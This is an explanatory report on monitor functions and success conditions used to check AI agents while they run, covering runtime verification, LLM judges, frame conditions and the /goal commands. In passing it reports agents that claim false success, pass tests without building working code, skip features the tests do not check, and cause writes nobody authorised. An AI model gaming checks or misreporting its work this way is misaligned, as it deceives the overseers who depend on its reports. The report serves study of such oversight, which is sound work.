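# Checking an AI agent's plan with monitor functions: programmatic success conditions as runtime oversight

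## Agents, plans and monitor functions

A monitor function is a short program that runs while an AI agent works and tests whether the agent has reached a particular point in its plan. The technique belongs to runtime verification, an older branch of computer science in which one program checks another as it runs. In this newer use, the monitored system is a language model. That model has often written the plan itself, as a list of steps, a few minutes earlier, and a language model may also write the code that tests each step.

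### What an agent does

There is no settled definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". The programmer Simon Willison says an agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The two definitions are similar enough to combine, so in this report an agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading their results over many steps.

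A tool is an operation that a developer makes available to the model, such as listing a folder, moving a file or sending an email. The model produces only text. To use a tool, it writes a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software outside the model then carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation for the model to read. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. After each result, the model either requests another operation or writes a closing message, which ends the loop.

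Suppose an office agent is asked to move all the July invoices to an archive folder, add them up, and email the total to Dana. The model requests a listing of the invoices folder and gets back a few dozen file names. It requests a move for each file dated July, then reads the amounts, stores a total, and requests an email. A program can now inspect the environment state and the trace. The environment state is the set of facts about the system the agent acts on, such as which files are in which folder and what the mail server has sent. The trace is the ordered record of the agent's tool calls, their arguments and their results.

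By contrast, nothing in the loop ties the agent's closing message to the state of the mail server. The message might read "All done, I've sent Dana the total", but the email exists only if the model emitted the request, the mail software accepted it and the address was right. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may end by saying the flight is booked, while the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. A report is good evidence when it would have been different had the facts been different, and an agent's closing message often fails that test. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, documents this mismatch between message and outcome as "false success".

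A person who approved every action would catch some of this, but fewer people do so as they get used to the tools. According to Anthropic's figures from early 2026 for Claude Code, its programming agent, newer users let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. By early 2026, the agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work had passed 45 minutes.

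### Plans, subgoals and success conditions

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions drawn from the agent's tools, each paired with the state that precedes it. This definition suits checking whether any action is dangerous, but it is too fine-grained for checking whether the work got done, because different actions can produce the same result. For example, an agent can archive invoices one at a time or all in a single command. The more useful unit for this purpose is the subgoal, an intermediate result that the plan requires.

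A success condition is a statement that a program can test and that should be true exactly when the subgoal has been reached. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriMAP, a system in which a planning model splits a task into subtasks and writes success conditions for each one as part of the plan. The conditions are Python code when the output has a definite form, and ordinary-language instructions for another model when the output calls for judgment.

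The invoice job has three subgoals, and a planner might write checks like these for them. In the checks, `start` is a snapshot of the files from before the agent began, `now` is their current state, and the archive folder starts empty.

```python
# Subgoal 1: the July invoices are in the archive folder
def invoices_archived(start, now):
    july = {f for f in start.files("invoices") if f.startswith("2026-07")}
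    return july <= now.files("archive") and july.isdisjoint(now.files("invoices"))

# Subgoal 2: total.txt holds the sum of the July invoices
def total_recorded(now):
    return now.number("total.txt") == sum(amount(f) for f in now.files("archive"))

# Subgoal 3: Dana has an email that gives the total
def total_emailed(now):
    total = str(now.number("total.txt"))
    return any(m.to == "dana@example.com" and total in m.body
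               for m in now.sent_mail())
```

The first function collects the names of the July files, then checks that they are all in the archive and that none remain in the old folder. It doesn't check any other files, so an agent that moves the entire folder, including the June and August files, also passes.

The second function compares the stored total with the sum of the invoices in the archive, but it doesn't check that they are the right invoices. If the first step wrongly added an August invoice and the first check missed it, that invoice is counted in both the total and the sum. The two figures match, so the check passes and Dana receives the wrong total.

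The third function checks whether a message containing the right figure, 12480.5, was sent to the right address. It doesn't check tone, so an insulting email could also pass.

Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. One more line of code, comparing the location of every other file with the snapshot, would close the first. A comparison with the accounts ledger would close much of the second, if somebody thought to make it. Rudeness is harder to check with code. In its example of a customer-support agent, Anthropic uses a state check for the ticket's status and leaves tone to an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a condition in ordinary language has been met.

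### Monitor functions and verdicts

A success condition is a statement, and a monitor function is the program that evaluates it on the state or the trace during execution. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on the older discipline of that name, describes a monitor as observing an execution step by step and returning one of three verdicts based on what it has observed so far: true, false, or a question mark for remaining uncertainty. For the subgoals of a plan, the corresponding verdicts are satisfied, violated and unknown.

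Many monitors have only two outputs, with no third for a check that could not be completed. If the mail server is down when `total_emailed` runs, the function has no basis for either answer. If a programmer wraps it in an error handler that returns `False`, whoever reads the result cannot tell whether there is no email or the mailbox did not open. The same problem arose in the scoring for *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well agents write such checks. A checker that catches its own internal error and returns a failure counts as having made a valid decision, although it may never have finished checking.

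In Bollig's scheme, "true" means that the observations so far guarantee the property, whatever the system does next. The invoice checks can't establish that, because the files may be in the archive at three o'clock and back in the old folder ten minutes later if a later step goes wrong. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) applies a notation for monitors, the Runtime Monitoring Language, to the training of AI systems. Because a property can hold now and fail later, this notation has four verdicts: true, currently true, currently false and false. A "satisfied" from `invoices_archived` is only "currently true", so a careful designer would run the check again at the end of the job.

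A "violated" result is usually provisional too. It means the condition was false when the check ran, often while the agent could still try again. In VeriMAP, a failed check sends the subtask back with an explanation or an error trace, for up to three attempts by default, before the planner writes a new plan.

Monitors of this kind already exist for office work. *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (Borrajo, Canonaco and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant from the bank JPMorganChase. A language model turns a request into a formal planning problem, a conventional planning program finds the steps, and Boolean Python functions test whether an action had its expected effect. If an action fails, the system makes a new plan. The paper's example function, for the action that reads a data file, tests only whether the result is a dataframe, the standard Python object for a table. A table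 from the wrong file or one with no rows would pass.

Robotics researchers had a similar idea somewhat earlier. *Code-as-Monitor* (2024) describes a system in which a model writes monitor code for each subgoal of a robot's task. The paper distinguishes conditions that must hold throughout (the bread stays in the pan) from those that must hold on completion (the pan is directly above the stove). All three invoice checks test completion conditions. A rule that no file outside July may move at any point would have to hold throughout, and it would have caught the agent that emptied the whole folder.

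### False acceptance and false rejection

A success condition should be true exactly when the agent has reached the subgoal. A false acceptance is a check that passes when the agent has not reached the subgoal, and a false rejection is one that fails when it has.

| | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Subgoal reached** | Correct acceptance: Dana has the right total, and the check finds the email | False rejection: the email gives the total as $12,480.50, and the check searches for the characters 12480.5 |
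| **Subgoal not reached** | False acceptance: the total includes an August invoice, and so does the sum the check compares it with | Correct rejection: the agent never sent an email, and the check finds none |

The false rejection in the table occurs because the agent wrote the amount with a comma, while the function looks for it as Python prints it, without one. The table has no cell for an "unknown" verdict, so anyone who reports error rates has to decide how to count it. Yin and colleagues include missing decisions in the total but don't count them as correct.

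Much of the literature uses "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but papers use them in opposite senses. For Xu and colleagues, a false positive is a failed execution that the check marks as passing. For Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation on monitoring robots, a false positive is an alarm on a run that was going well. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), on agents that manage computer infrastructure, uses the phrase as Agia does, for monitors that fire on harmless runs. Both usages are correct, because "positive" refers to whatever the test is meant to detect, and some of these tests detect success while others detect trouble. A reader who misses the difference will mistake a monitor that raises false alarms for one that misses real trouble. "False acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid the problem, and the figures in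 all of these papers can be converted to those terms.

The reliability of a monitor's verdict depends on how often the agent fails as well as on the monitor's error rates. Suppose the agent does the invoice job 100 times and gets the email right in 90 of them. The monitor wrongly rejects 10 of the 90 good runs and wrongly accepts 2 of the 10 bad ones. It therefore issues 18 rejections, of which 10 are false, and 82 acceptances, of which 2 are false. A person who investigates each rejection will find nothing wrong more than half the time, even though the monitor judged 88 of the 100 runs correctly. If the agent failed more often, a larger share of the same monitor's rejections would be correct. The two false acceptances can reasonably be reported as 20 percent of the failed runs or 2 percent of all runs, so an error rate is ambiguous unless its denominator is stated.

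### Proofs, training scores and the reading of reasoning

A monitor function checks only the execution that takes place, and it can do so without a model of the system, for example by looking at the contents of a folder. Model checking, the classic method for proving something about a plan before it runs, explores every execution that such a model allows. *Soteria* (2026) combines the two approaches by pairing formal verification of the plan with enforcement at runtime.

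A monitor function and a training score may use identical code but differ in how they are used. Yin and colleagues study checks that can also decide which attempts earn a reward in training or enter the training data. A training score changes the model and therefore its later behavior, while a monitor's result affects the run in progress, for instance by prompting a retry or a message to a person. If `total_emailed` lets one rude email through as a monitor, Dana receives that email, but the same function used as a reward would give rude and polite emails equal credit in every round of training.

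Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and a second model can read that text for signs of error or bad intent. A monitor function does not use the reasoning, so it is unaffected when the reasoning reaches a false conclusion, as in the traces Advani describes that "rationalize completion rather than verify it". For the same reason, it cannot detect a bad intention until that intention shows up in a tool call or a changed file.

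## What makes a success condition checkable

Each of the three invoice checks reads data: a folder listing, a stored number, or a list of sent mail. If the data would be the same whether or not the agent had reached the subgoal, better code can't make the check reliable. A check may also run before the event that would settle the condition, and that event may never happen. Both problems affect even exactly defined conditions. Goals such as a polite tone have the further problem that nobody has defined them exactly.

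### Conditions and observations

A success condition is a predicate, a function that returns true or false. `total_recorded` is a predicate on states, because it depends only on the files as they are now. "No file outside July has moved" is a predicate on traces, because an agent could move an August invoice out of its folder and back again, and only the record of tool calls would show that it had moved.

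A monitor rarely has the full state *s*. It reads only an observation, *o(s)*. It can decide a condition *C* only if *C* has the same value in any two possible states that give the same observation, so that *o(s)* = *o(t)* implies *C(s)* = *C(t)*. The monitor computes its verdict from the observation, so it gives the same verdict in both states. If *C* is true in one and false in the other, the verdict is wrong in one of them. If no such pair exists, every observation has a single correct verdict, which a monitor could in principle look up in a table.

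Suppose a plan's success condition is that a warehouse door is closed, but the door's "sensor" only outputs the last command the controller sent. If the controller sends "close" and a pallet blocks the door, the sensor outputs "close", just as it does when the door shuts. A contact switch on the door frame would fix this, but a cleverer program wouldn't, because its input would be the same in both cases. The existing sensor is adequate for checking that the controller has sent the close command, and it's easy to write that check and mislabel it "door closed".

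Both states must also be possible. If nothing could block the door, the command would be good evidence of its position. So calling a condition checkable means assuming something about what can go wrong.

Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, point out that standard monitors treat any fact missing from the trace as false, which is a strong assumption. Their alternative records which facts a monitor cannot tell apart and gives each fact separate labels for "known to be true" and "known to be false". They test it on a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. If the rover's camera doesn't report a cut in a barrel, the barrel may be intact, or the camera may have failed.

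Software also has hidden state. AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, and *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes two AppWorld runs whose final states passed a database check for equality. An identical later call gave different results in the two runs because their random number generators were in different states, which the check did not compare. That omission is harmless if the job is over, but it matters if a later step depends on the generator.

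### What a finite trace can settle

While an agent is working, its monitor has only the beginning of a trace. Researchers in runtime verification usually write conditions on traces in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. LTL defines truth over infinite traces, so checking a condition at runtime requires working out what a finite beginning can establish.

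| Condition | Can a finite trace refute it? | Can a finite trace confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| X never happens | Yes, at the first X | No, X may still happen |
| X eventually happens | No, X may still happen | Yes, at the first X |
| X does not happen before Y | Yes, if X comes first | Yes, if Y comes first |
| Every request is eventually answered | No | No |
| Every request is answered within ten minutes | Yes, when one has waited ten minutes | No, another request may come |
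| X happens by 5 p.m. | Yes, at 5 p.m. | Yes, at the first X |

The condition in the fourth row, that every request is eventually answered, can still be satisfied or violated after any finite trace of requests and answers. It is satisfied if every open request is then answered and no new ones arrive, and violated if a new request arrives and is never answered. A monitor could therefore run for years without reaching a verdict.

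Conditions that a monitor can never confirm or refute are common in practice. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a survey of specifications. For 43 of the formulas, the monitor could only output "inconclusive".

Adding a deadline makes the request condition refutable, because a single overdue request violates it. The deadline also makes the condition stricter. An answer after eleven minutes satisfies "eventually" but violates "within ten minutes", so if the real goal was only that someone should answer, the new check falsely rejects it.

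The monitor also needs a clock. If 5 p.m. passes without an email, no entry is added to the trace, so a monitor that runs only after tool calls could detect the missed deadline hours late. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) proposes that each inconclusive verdict include the minimum wait before a conclusive one is possible. An operator would then know how long to wait before checking again.

The end of the run is also a deadline. If `total_emailed` finds no email when the agent writes its closing message, no later step of that run will send it. This deadline applies only to the agent's own actions, since Dana's reply may come the next day.

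### Verdicts with a third value

The three verdicts described in Bollig's lecture notes go back to a 2006 paper by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Monitoring of real-time properties*. Given a finite trace and a formula, their monitor returns

- true, if every infinite continuation of the trace satisfies the formula;
- false, if no continuation satisfies it;
- "?", or inconclusive, in every other case.

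The argument for a third value, besides true and false, starts from the formula "p never happens". Before any p has occurred, a two-valued monitor must report true or false. "False" is wrong, and "true" is misleading because the next event may be a p. The three-valued definition also ensures that the monitor raises an alarm as early as possible, at the first event after which no future could satisfy the formula. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) has since rebuilt the logic from its own definitions, with computer-checked proofs.

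The "?" expresses uncertainty about the future. The monitor has a complete record of what has happened so far, and the rest of the trace could still satisfy or violate the condition. With the blocked door, the uncertainty is about the present. A monitor for agents needs an "unknown" verdict for both, but the appropriate responses differ. Waiting may resolve uncertainty about the future, but it won't help if the sensor never measures the door's position.

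*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) presents a system for handling delayed updates. Suppose an agent asks a service to send a welcome message and the connection times out. The service may have sent the message anyway, so an agent that simply tries again may send a second copy. The system adds a layer of software around the tool that waits, then runs a verifier to test whether the action had its intended effect. The verifier returns true, false or unknown.

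If the verdict is true, the wrapper reports success. If it is false, the wrapper repeats the action with an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognize a repeated request and ignore it. If it is unknown, the wrapper waits and checks again without repeating the action. The verifier may only read the state, so repeated checks cannot do damage.

The verifier needs an unknown verdict because many databases copy each change to several machines, and a read that comes too soon may reach a machine that doesn't have the change yet. Until the change arrives, a read from that machine returns the same result whether or not the message was sent. A missing record is good evidence of failure only after the service's longest possible delay has passed, so this condition also becomes checkable with a deadline.

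Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulator that injected faults, with one small model, two tasks and 25 runs for each combination of task, fault rate and method. These are their results at the highest fault rate:

| Task | Success, plain retry | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, plain retry | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

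The drop in duplicates is large, but the comparison favors the wrapper because the baseline agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Mansoor and colleagues also call the drop significant in every setting, although their table gives p-values of 0.0502 and 0.0622 for the customer task at the low and medium fault rates, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

In a separate test on the customer task, about 58 percent of runs succeeded with retrying alone, about 72 percent with checking and then retrying, and about 80 percent with checking alone. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from the check. The published success condition tests the customer's status and activation time but doesn't count the welcome messages, so a run that sends two can still pass.

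### Temporal rules and LLM judges

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) compares two ways to check whether an agent followed a rule about the order of events: an LLM judge that reads the whole trace, and a monitor based on three-valued LTL. In the monitoring system, TRAC, a labeler, which can be a language model, marks the basic facts at each step, such as "the agent took the knife". An ordinary algorithm then rewrites the rule into whatever remains to be satisfied. After a pickup, for example, "eventually pick it up and later put it down" becomes "eventually put it down". If the rule reduces to "true", the agent has satisfied it, and if it reduces to "false", the agent has violated it.

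Alamdari and colleagues tested each auditor on logs from language-model agents in a truck-delivery problem, a cooking game and a simulated science lab. They scored the auditors with F1, which penalizes both missed violations and false alarms. Under one cooking rule, an agent that takes the knife must cut something within the next four steps, and an auditor must report a violation at the fourth step and no earlier.

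TRAC with a language model as labeler scored highest, and even small labeling models did better with TRAC than the largest models did as judges. Giving the judges a correct list of the facts at every step did not reliably help. This suggests that the judges had more trouble combining facts over time than recognizing them.

The scoring somewhat favors TRAC, because the answer key is TRAC's own output with perfect labels. A judge that read an ambiguous English rule differently from its LTL translation would lose points. A second experiment avoids some of this by asking only whether event A occurs and event B follows later in artificial traces. Smaller models began to fail when about ten steps separated the two events, and fell almost to chance as the distance grew. Frontier models handled this simple rule well but showed a similar decline on a more complex one. The models in the log comparison,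 including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well behind the frontier, so the performance gap may have changed. The algorithm's advantage on correctly labeled facts doesn't depend on the model, because it applies the rule mechanically.

The labels are the weak point. Language models labeled 98 or 99 percent of facts correctly in the science lab, but only 77 to 79 percent in the truck problem. Some rules also can't be checked even when the formula is good. Alamdari and colleagues open with the rule that a valid invoice must eventually be paid, whether at once or months later. Under their definition of the verdicts, a running monitor for that rule would return "not violated or satisfied yet" forever, so the rule needs a due date to be checkable.

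### Reaching a condition and keeping it true

"The July invoices are in the archive" could mean that they get there at some point, that they are there when the job ends, or that they stay there from some point on. The first meaning is an "eventually" condition, and a single check that finds them there confirms it. The second requires a check when the job ends. The third is an "eventually always" condition, and as with unanswered requests, no finite trace can settle it without an end date, because the files might be moved out tomorrow and put back the day after.

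A monitor can stop checking a condition once it is met if the result can't be undone. A message sent to Dana stays sent, so `total_emailed` needs no second check unless somebody can delete entries from the sent-mail list. `invoices_archived` does need one, because files can be moved back out of the archive. If the condition has to hold throughout the job, checking between steps may not be enough, since a single command could move a file out of the archive, use it and put it back before the next check. A log of every file operation would show the move, which a series of folder listings would miss.

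### Checking that nothing else changed

An agent that archives the entire folder still passes the `invoices_archived` check. To rule that out, a specification needs a postcondition, which states the changes the task requires, and a frame condition, which states that everything else must stay the same.

AppWorld's tests check both that the agent made the requested changes and that it changed nothing else. According to *ProST* (2025), which uses the benchmark, AppWorld has 750 tasks across nine simulated apps backed by 101 database tables, and people wrote the assertions that test the final state of the database. One task asks the agent to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. Its tests compare each new request with the expected share. To catch collateral damage, meaning changes nobody asked for, they also check which tables changed and whether the agent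 edited or deleted any existing request.

In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tried to get past these tests by adding one deliberate error to each correct solution. The tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work, including runs that reported success but did nothing. They were less reliable at catching repeated writes. Repeating the last write changed the data in five of 16 task types, and the tests missed the change in two of those five.

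The dinner task was one of the two task types. The correct solution sends three requests, but a run that sent one of them twice also passed, because the tests match requests to coworkers by recipient and treated the duplicate and the original as one entry. Adding one assertion about the number of new records to the tests for each task type rejected every duplicate and still accepted every correct solution. Abrich designed the errors after reading the tests, so the counts show that the gaps exist but don't measure how common they are. The fix is also narrow. In one archived run of the other task, which adds songs to a queue, the agent also started playing music, and the run passed both the old and new tests.

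In WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser, a script in the page sets a flag when a run edits a form field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which erases the flag. When Abrich called the checker once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field. Checking after every entry caught many such edits but missed those in which a text field came last, probably because the browser registers a change to a text field only when the cursor leaves it. A modified checker that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 faulty runs in its test. A monitor for a condition on traces therefore needs a record that lasts until the check runs.

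A more general approach treats every unexpected change as an error. *Agent-Diff* (2026) compares the states before and after a run, and requires each difference to match an assertion or involve a field explicitly listed as an exception, such as a timestamp. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a correct version prepared in advance, which also exposes duplicates and changes to unrelated records. Both methods require more preparation than a single assertion, and a prepared final state is awkward when a task has several acceptable outcomes.

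The frame condition can also apply to the trace. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABench, a set of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the writes the user has authorized. It counts any successful write that isn't on the list as collateral damage. Across 11 models, 15.2 percent of all runs caused collateral damage, and so did 12.8 percent of the runs that met their goal. Much of this damage comes from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should ask a question and any write counts as a violation. Without those tasks, the figure for runs that met their goal falls to 4.1 percent. Because the measure compares sets of writes, it doesn't count a second identical copy of an authorized write as damage. Abrich found a similar gap in AppWorld.

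### Sorting the invoice conditions

The table applies these tests to eight possible conditions for the invoice job, assuming the monitor can read the folders, the sent mail, Dana's replies and a complete log of tool calls and file operations.

| Condition | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All July invoices are in the archive when the job ends | Checkable | A final folder listing, compared with the starting snapshot, settles it |
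| No file outside July moves during the job | Checkable | One move in the log refutes it, and the end of the job confirms it |
| The agent stores the total before it emails Dana | Checkable | Whichever event comes first settles it |
| Exactly one email to Dana gives the total when the job ends | Checkable | The monitor can count the messages in the sent mail |
| Dana replies to the email | Checkable with a deadline | Without one, a missing reply may still come |
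| Every invoice that arrives later also reaches the archive | Checkable with a deadline | With a limit of one day, a single overdue invoice refutes it |
| Dana has read the email | Not checkable | If she doesn't reply, the monitor's data are the same whether she has read it or not |
| Each invoice is for work the supplier really did | Not checkable | A genuine invoice and a false one can be identical files |

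The groups would change with different data. If the sent-mail list took a few minutes to update, the fourth condition would need a deadline as well. Access to the company's delivery records would make the last condition partly checkable, if whoever signed for each delivery had looked inside the box.

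## Open-ended goals and what is lost by making them checkable

The eight invoice conditions are all fairly exact, even the two that no monitor could check, but the request "Write Dana a helpful email" is vague. Before a monitor can test it, somebody has to replace it with a condition that a program can evaluate, and the replacement may be easier for an agent to satisfy than the request.

### The argument from testable proxies

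The worry has four steps:

1. The user wants *G*, such as a helpful email.
2. A program can test only *C*, such as an email to Dana that contains the right total.
3. The designer chose *C* because a program can test it.
4. So effort directed at *C* may leave part of *G* undone.

*G* often doesn't exist, or is incomplete, when the work starts, although the argument assumes otherwise. Wang, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Verification Horizon*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team about training coding agents, that people often can't state everything they expect until a counterexample exposes an omission. A manager may realize he wanted the email to mention an unusual invoice only when he reads a draft that leaves it out. This makes the designer's position worse, because nobody can list in advance what *C* omits.

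The second step is false for some goals. If the user only wants the July invoices to be in the archive when the job ends, a folder listing tests *G* itself. An LLM judge lets a program test more things, but its verdict on "is this email helpful?" is still a *C*, because it depends on what one model classes as helpful, which may differ from what helps Dana.

A condition chosen because it is testable can still be a good one, since many informative facts are easy to measure. But choosing conditions this way systematically leaves out the parts of *G* that are hard to test, however many checks the designer writes.

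Whether the agent leaves those parts undone depends on how much it is working to pass the check. An agent that has never seen the check and is trying to help Dana will probably include the total along with everything else she needs, so a pass is some evidence that the rest of the email is good too. A pass is weaker evidence if the agent was working toward the check, or if somebody reran the job until it passed.

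Vaughan (2026), in *Building to the Test*, recounts an experiment that bears on this. Coding agents had to build a software library, and some of them had a test oracle, a program that showed whether their work passed. Some runs with the oracle earned a perfect score without a working library. Even where the agents did build one, they neglected what the oracle didn't test:

| Feature of the finished work | Runs without the oracle | Runs with the oracle |
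|---|---|---|
| The agent's own unit tests | All | None |
| Configuration file for publishing the package | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Strict type checking | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Six runs is a small sample, and an agent that already has tests has less reason to write its own. But that doesn't explain the missing configuration file.

One reply to the argument is to treat *C* as necessary for success but not sufficient. If every helpful email must contain the right total, failing the check proves that the email is unhelpful, while passing it rules out only that one fault. The designer still has to be right that *C* is necessary. The condition in `total_emailed` wasn't, because it rejected $12,480.50 for containing a comma, and Wang and colleagues describe coding tasks whose tests required a typographical error. The reply also fails if the system ends the job when *C* passes, because the system is then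 treating a necessary condition as sufficient.

Designers can also combine several partial checks, which helps when the checks miss different faults, as a check of the final files and a check of the trace usually do. But five checks on the wording of an email may all miss the same fault, such as advice that Dana doesn't need. False rejections also add up. If ten checks each independently reject 3 percent of good emails, about 26 percent of good emails will fail at least one.

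A person can review the parts that the program didn't check, and may notice a fault that nobody thought to list. This works only if the reviewer has time and knows which parts those are.

### Four ways to check a helpful email

Suppose Dana has to approve the July payments by Friday, and the printer's invoice is twice its usual size. A draft that gives the total, points out the printer's invoice and asks her to approve the payments by Friday is more helpful than one that says only "July total: 12480.5".

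The code check `total_emailed` passes both drafts. A designer could also require the word "Friday" and the printer's name, which would reject the first draft. But an email reading "12480.5 Friday printer" would pass, and a good email that said "by the end of the week" would fail. Code checks take almost no compute and return the same result every time, but each one covers only what its designer anticipated.

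An LLM judge might be given the condition "Dana can tell from this email what she has to do and by when." A competent judge would prefer the second draft and accept any clear wording of the deadline. However, it sees only the email. If Dana approved the printer's invoice last week, the warning wastes her time, and the judge has no way to detect that. As with the warehouse door, the remedy is to give the judge more data, such as Dana's recent mail, rather than to use a better judge.

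A scoring list, or rubric, divides helpfulness into items such as a correct total, a clear request and a suitable tone, and adds up the points. Unlike a single verdict, it shows where a draft is weak. But adding up the points lets other items make up for a serious error. With ten equally weighted items, a draft with the wrong total can still score 90 percent. The designer can make the total compulsory, but someone still has to decide which other items are too important for points elsewhere to offset.

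The research group Epoch AI uses rubrics to grade models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts a score of 65 percent as a failed task, because the group would reject or revise such work from an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

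With a **checkpoint for human review**, the agent saves a draft, and somebody who knows Dana reads it before the agent sends it. This catches the most problems, including the needless warning. But it takes a few minutes per email, delays the job until the reviewer is free, and depends on the reviewer still reading carefully at the fiftieth draft.

These methods work better together. Code can check the address and the total, a judge can reject drafts that make no clear request, and the reviewer can focus on whether the email suits Dana.

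### The /goal commands

In 2026 two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, gained a command that lets the user choose *C*. The user types `/goal` and a condition, and the agent keeps working over many turns until an evaluator accepts the result or another rule stops the loop. A turn is a stretch of work that normally ends with the agent returning control to the user. Willison (2026) reported the Codex version on April 30 in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*.

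In Claude Code, the condition also serves as the instruction. After each turn, the software sends the condition and the conversation so far to a separate model, normally a small and fast one. According to Anthropic's documentation, this evaluator returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible", with a short reason that guides the agent's next turn. These verdicts roughly match the true, inconclusive and false of a three-valued monitor, since "impossible" means the agent can't succeed whatever happens next. No verdict is reserved for missing evidence, so "not yet met" covers both an unfinished job and a finished one that the conversation doesn't show.

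The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. "All tests in test/auth pass" works because the agent runs the tests and the results appear in the conversation. If the agent then edits the code without rerunning them, the evaluator has to detect that the results are out of date. Anthropic also recommends naming one measurable end state, stating how the agent should prove it, and listing anything that must not change. An item on that list, such as "no other test file is modified", is a frame condition in ordinary language.

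Claude Code's `/goal` is a shortcut for one kind of Stop hook, a check that runs whenever the agent finishes a turn. Another kind runs a monitor function, a script that the user supplies in a settings file. The script can run the tests and read the results itself, so it doesn't depend on what the agent has displayed, and if it is well written, it gives the same verdict whenever the state is the same. But it can't check whether the work meets a design document's acceptance criteria until somebody has turned each criterion into code. The model evaluator behind `/goal` can attempt this from a one-sentence condition, using the evidence the agent has put in the conversation.

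Codex has no separate evaluator by default. According to OpenAI's *Prompting* guide, the goal text is both the starting prompt and the criteria Codex uses to decide whether the task is complete. *Codex /goal Implementation* (erbanku) explains that the working model marks the goal complete with a tool call. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a "completion audit" before this call. The audit's instructions forbid the model from treating proxy signals as proof, so passing tests aren't enough if the objective includes requirements the tests don't cover. In effect, OpenAI has put the argument about testable proxies into a prompt, but the model still has to apply it to its own work.

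| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| **Who states the condition** | The user | The user, or Codex at the user's request |
| **Who evaluates it** | A separate model, after each turn | The model that does the work |
| **Evidence** | The conversation, including the output of tools | Whatever the agent can read or run |
| **What stops the loop** | A verdict of "met" or "impossible", an error the user must fix, several turns without tool use, or the user | A decision that the goal is complete or blocked, an exhausted token budget, or the user |

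Claude Code's evaluator didn't do the work it judges, but it has access to less of that work than Codex does. Codex can open any relevant file, but if the model has misread the request, the same misreading may affect its judgment of whether the work is complete.

Repeated evaluation also makes a false acceptance more likely. Suppose an evaluator wrongly accepts an unfinished job 2 percent of the time, independently after each turn. If the agent can't finish the job, the loop has about a one-in-three chance of ending in a false acceptance within 20 turns. Anthropic suggests adding a limit such as "or stop after 20 turns", which also caps this risk.

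Both companies recommend the command for work whose end state the agent can verify. Anthropic's examples include moving a module to a new programming interface until everything compiles and the tests pass, splitting a large file until each part is under a size limit, and working through a list of labeled issues until none remain. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends migrations, large refactors, experiments and prototypes, and advises against a loose list of unrelated tasks. It says a goal should be "bigger than one prompt but smaller than an open-ended backlog", and suggests running `/plan` first if the goal is hard to define.

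Even in these examples, the condition leaves out part of the goal. An agent can empty a list of issues by closing them without fixing them, or split a file at points that make no sense to a programmer. OpenAI nevertheless tells users to treat `/goal` as a background task they don't need to monitor, because Codex stops when it is confident that it has met the condition. That advice is reasonable when *C* covers nearly all of *G* and mistakes do little harm. It might suit "Send Dana one email that gives the figure in total.txt", but it wouldn't suit "write Dana a helpful email".

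### Open-ended bug hunting

Finding security bugs in a large program is a much less obvious use for `/goal`, because nobody knows how many bugs there are, and a search that finds none may have missed them. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (July 2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes using Codex goals for this purpose on heavily audited open-source software.

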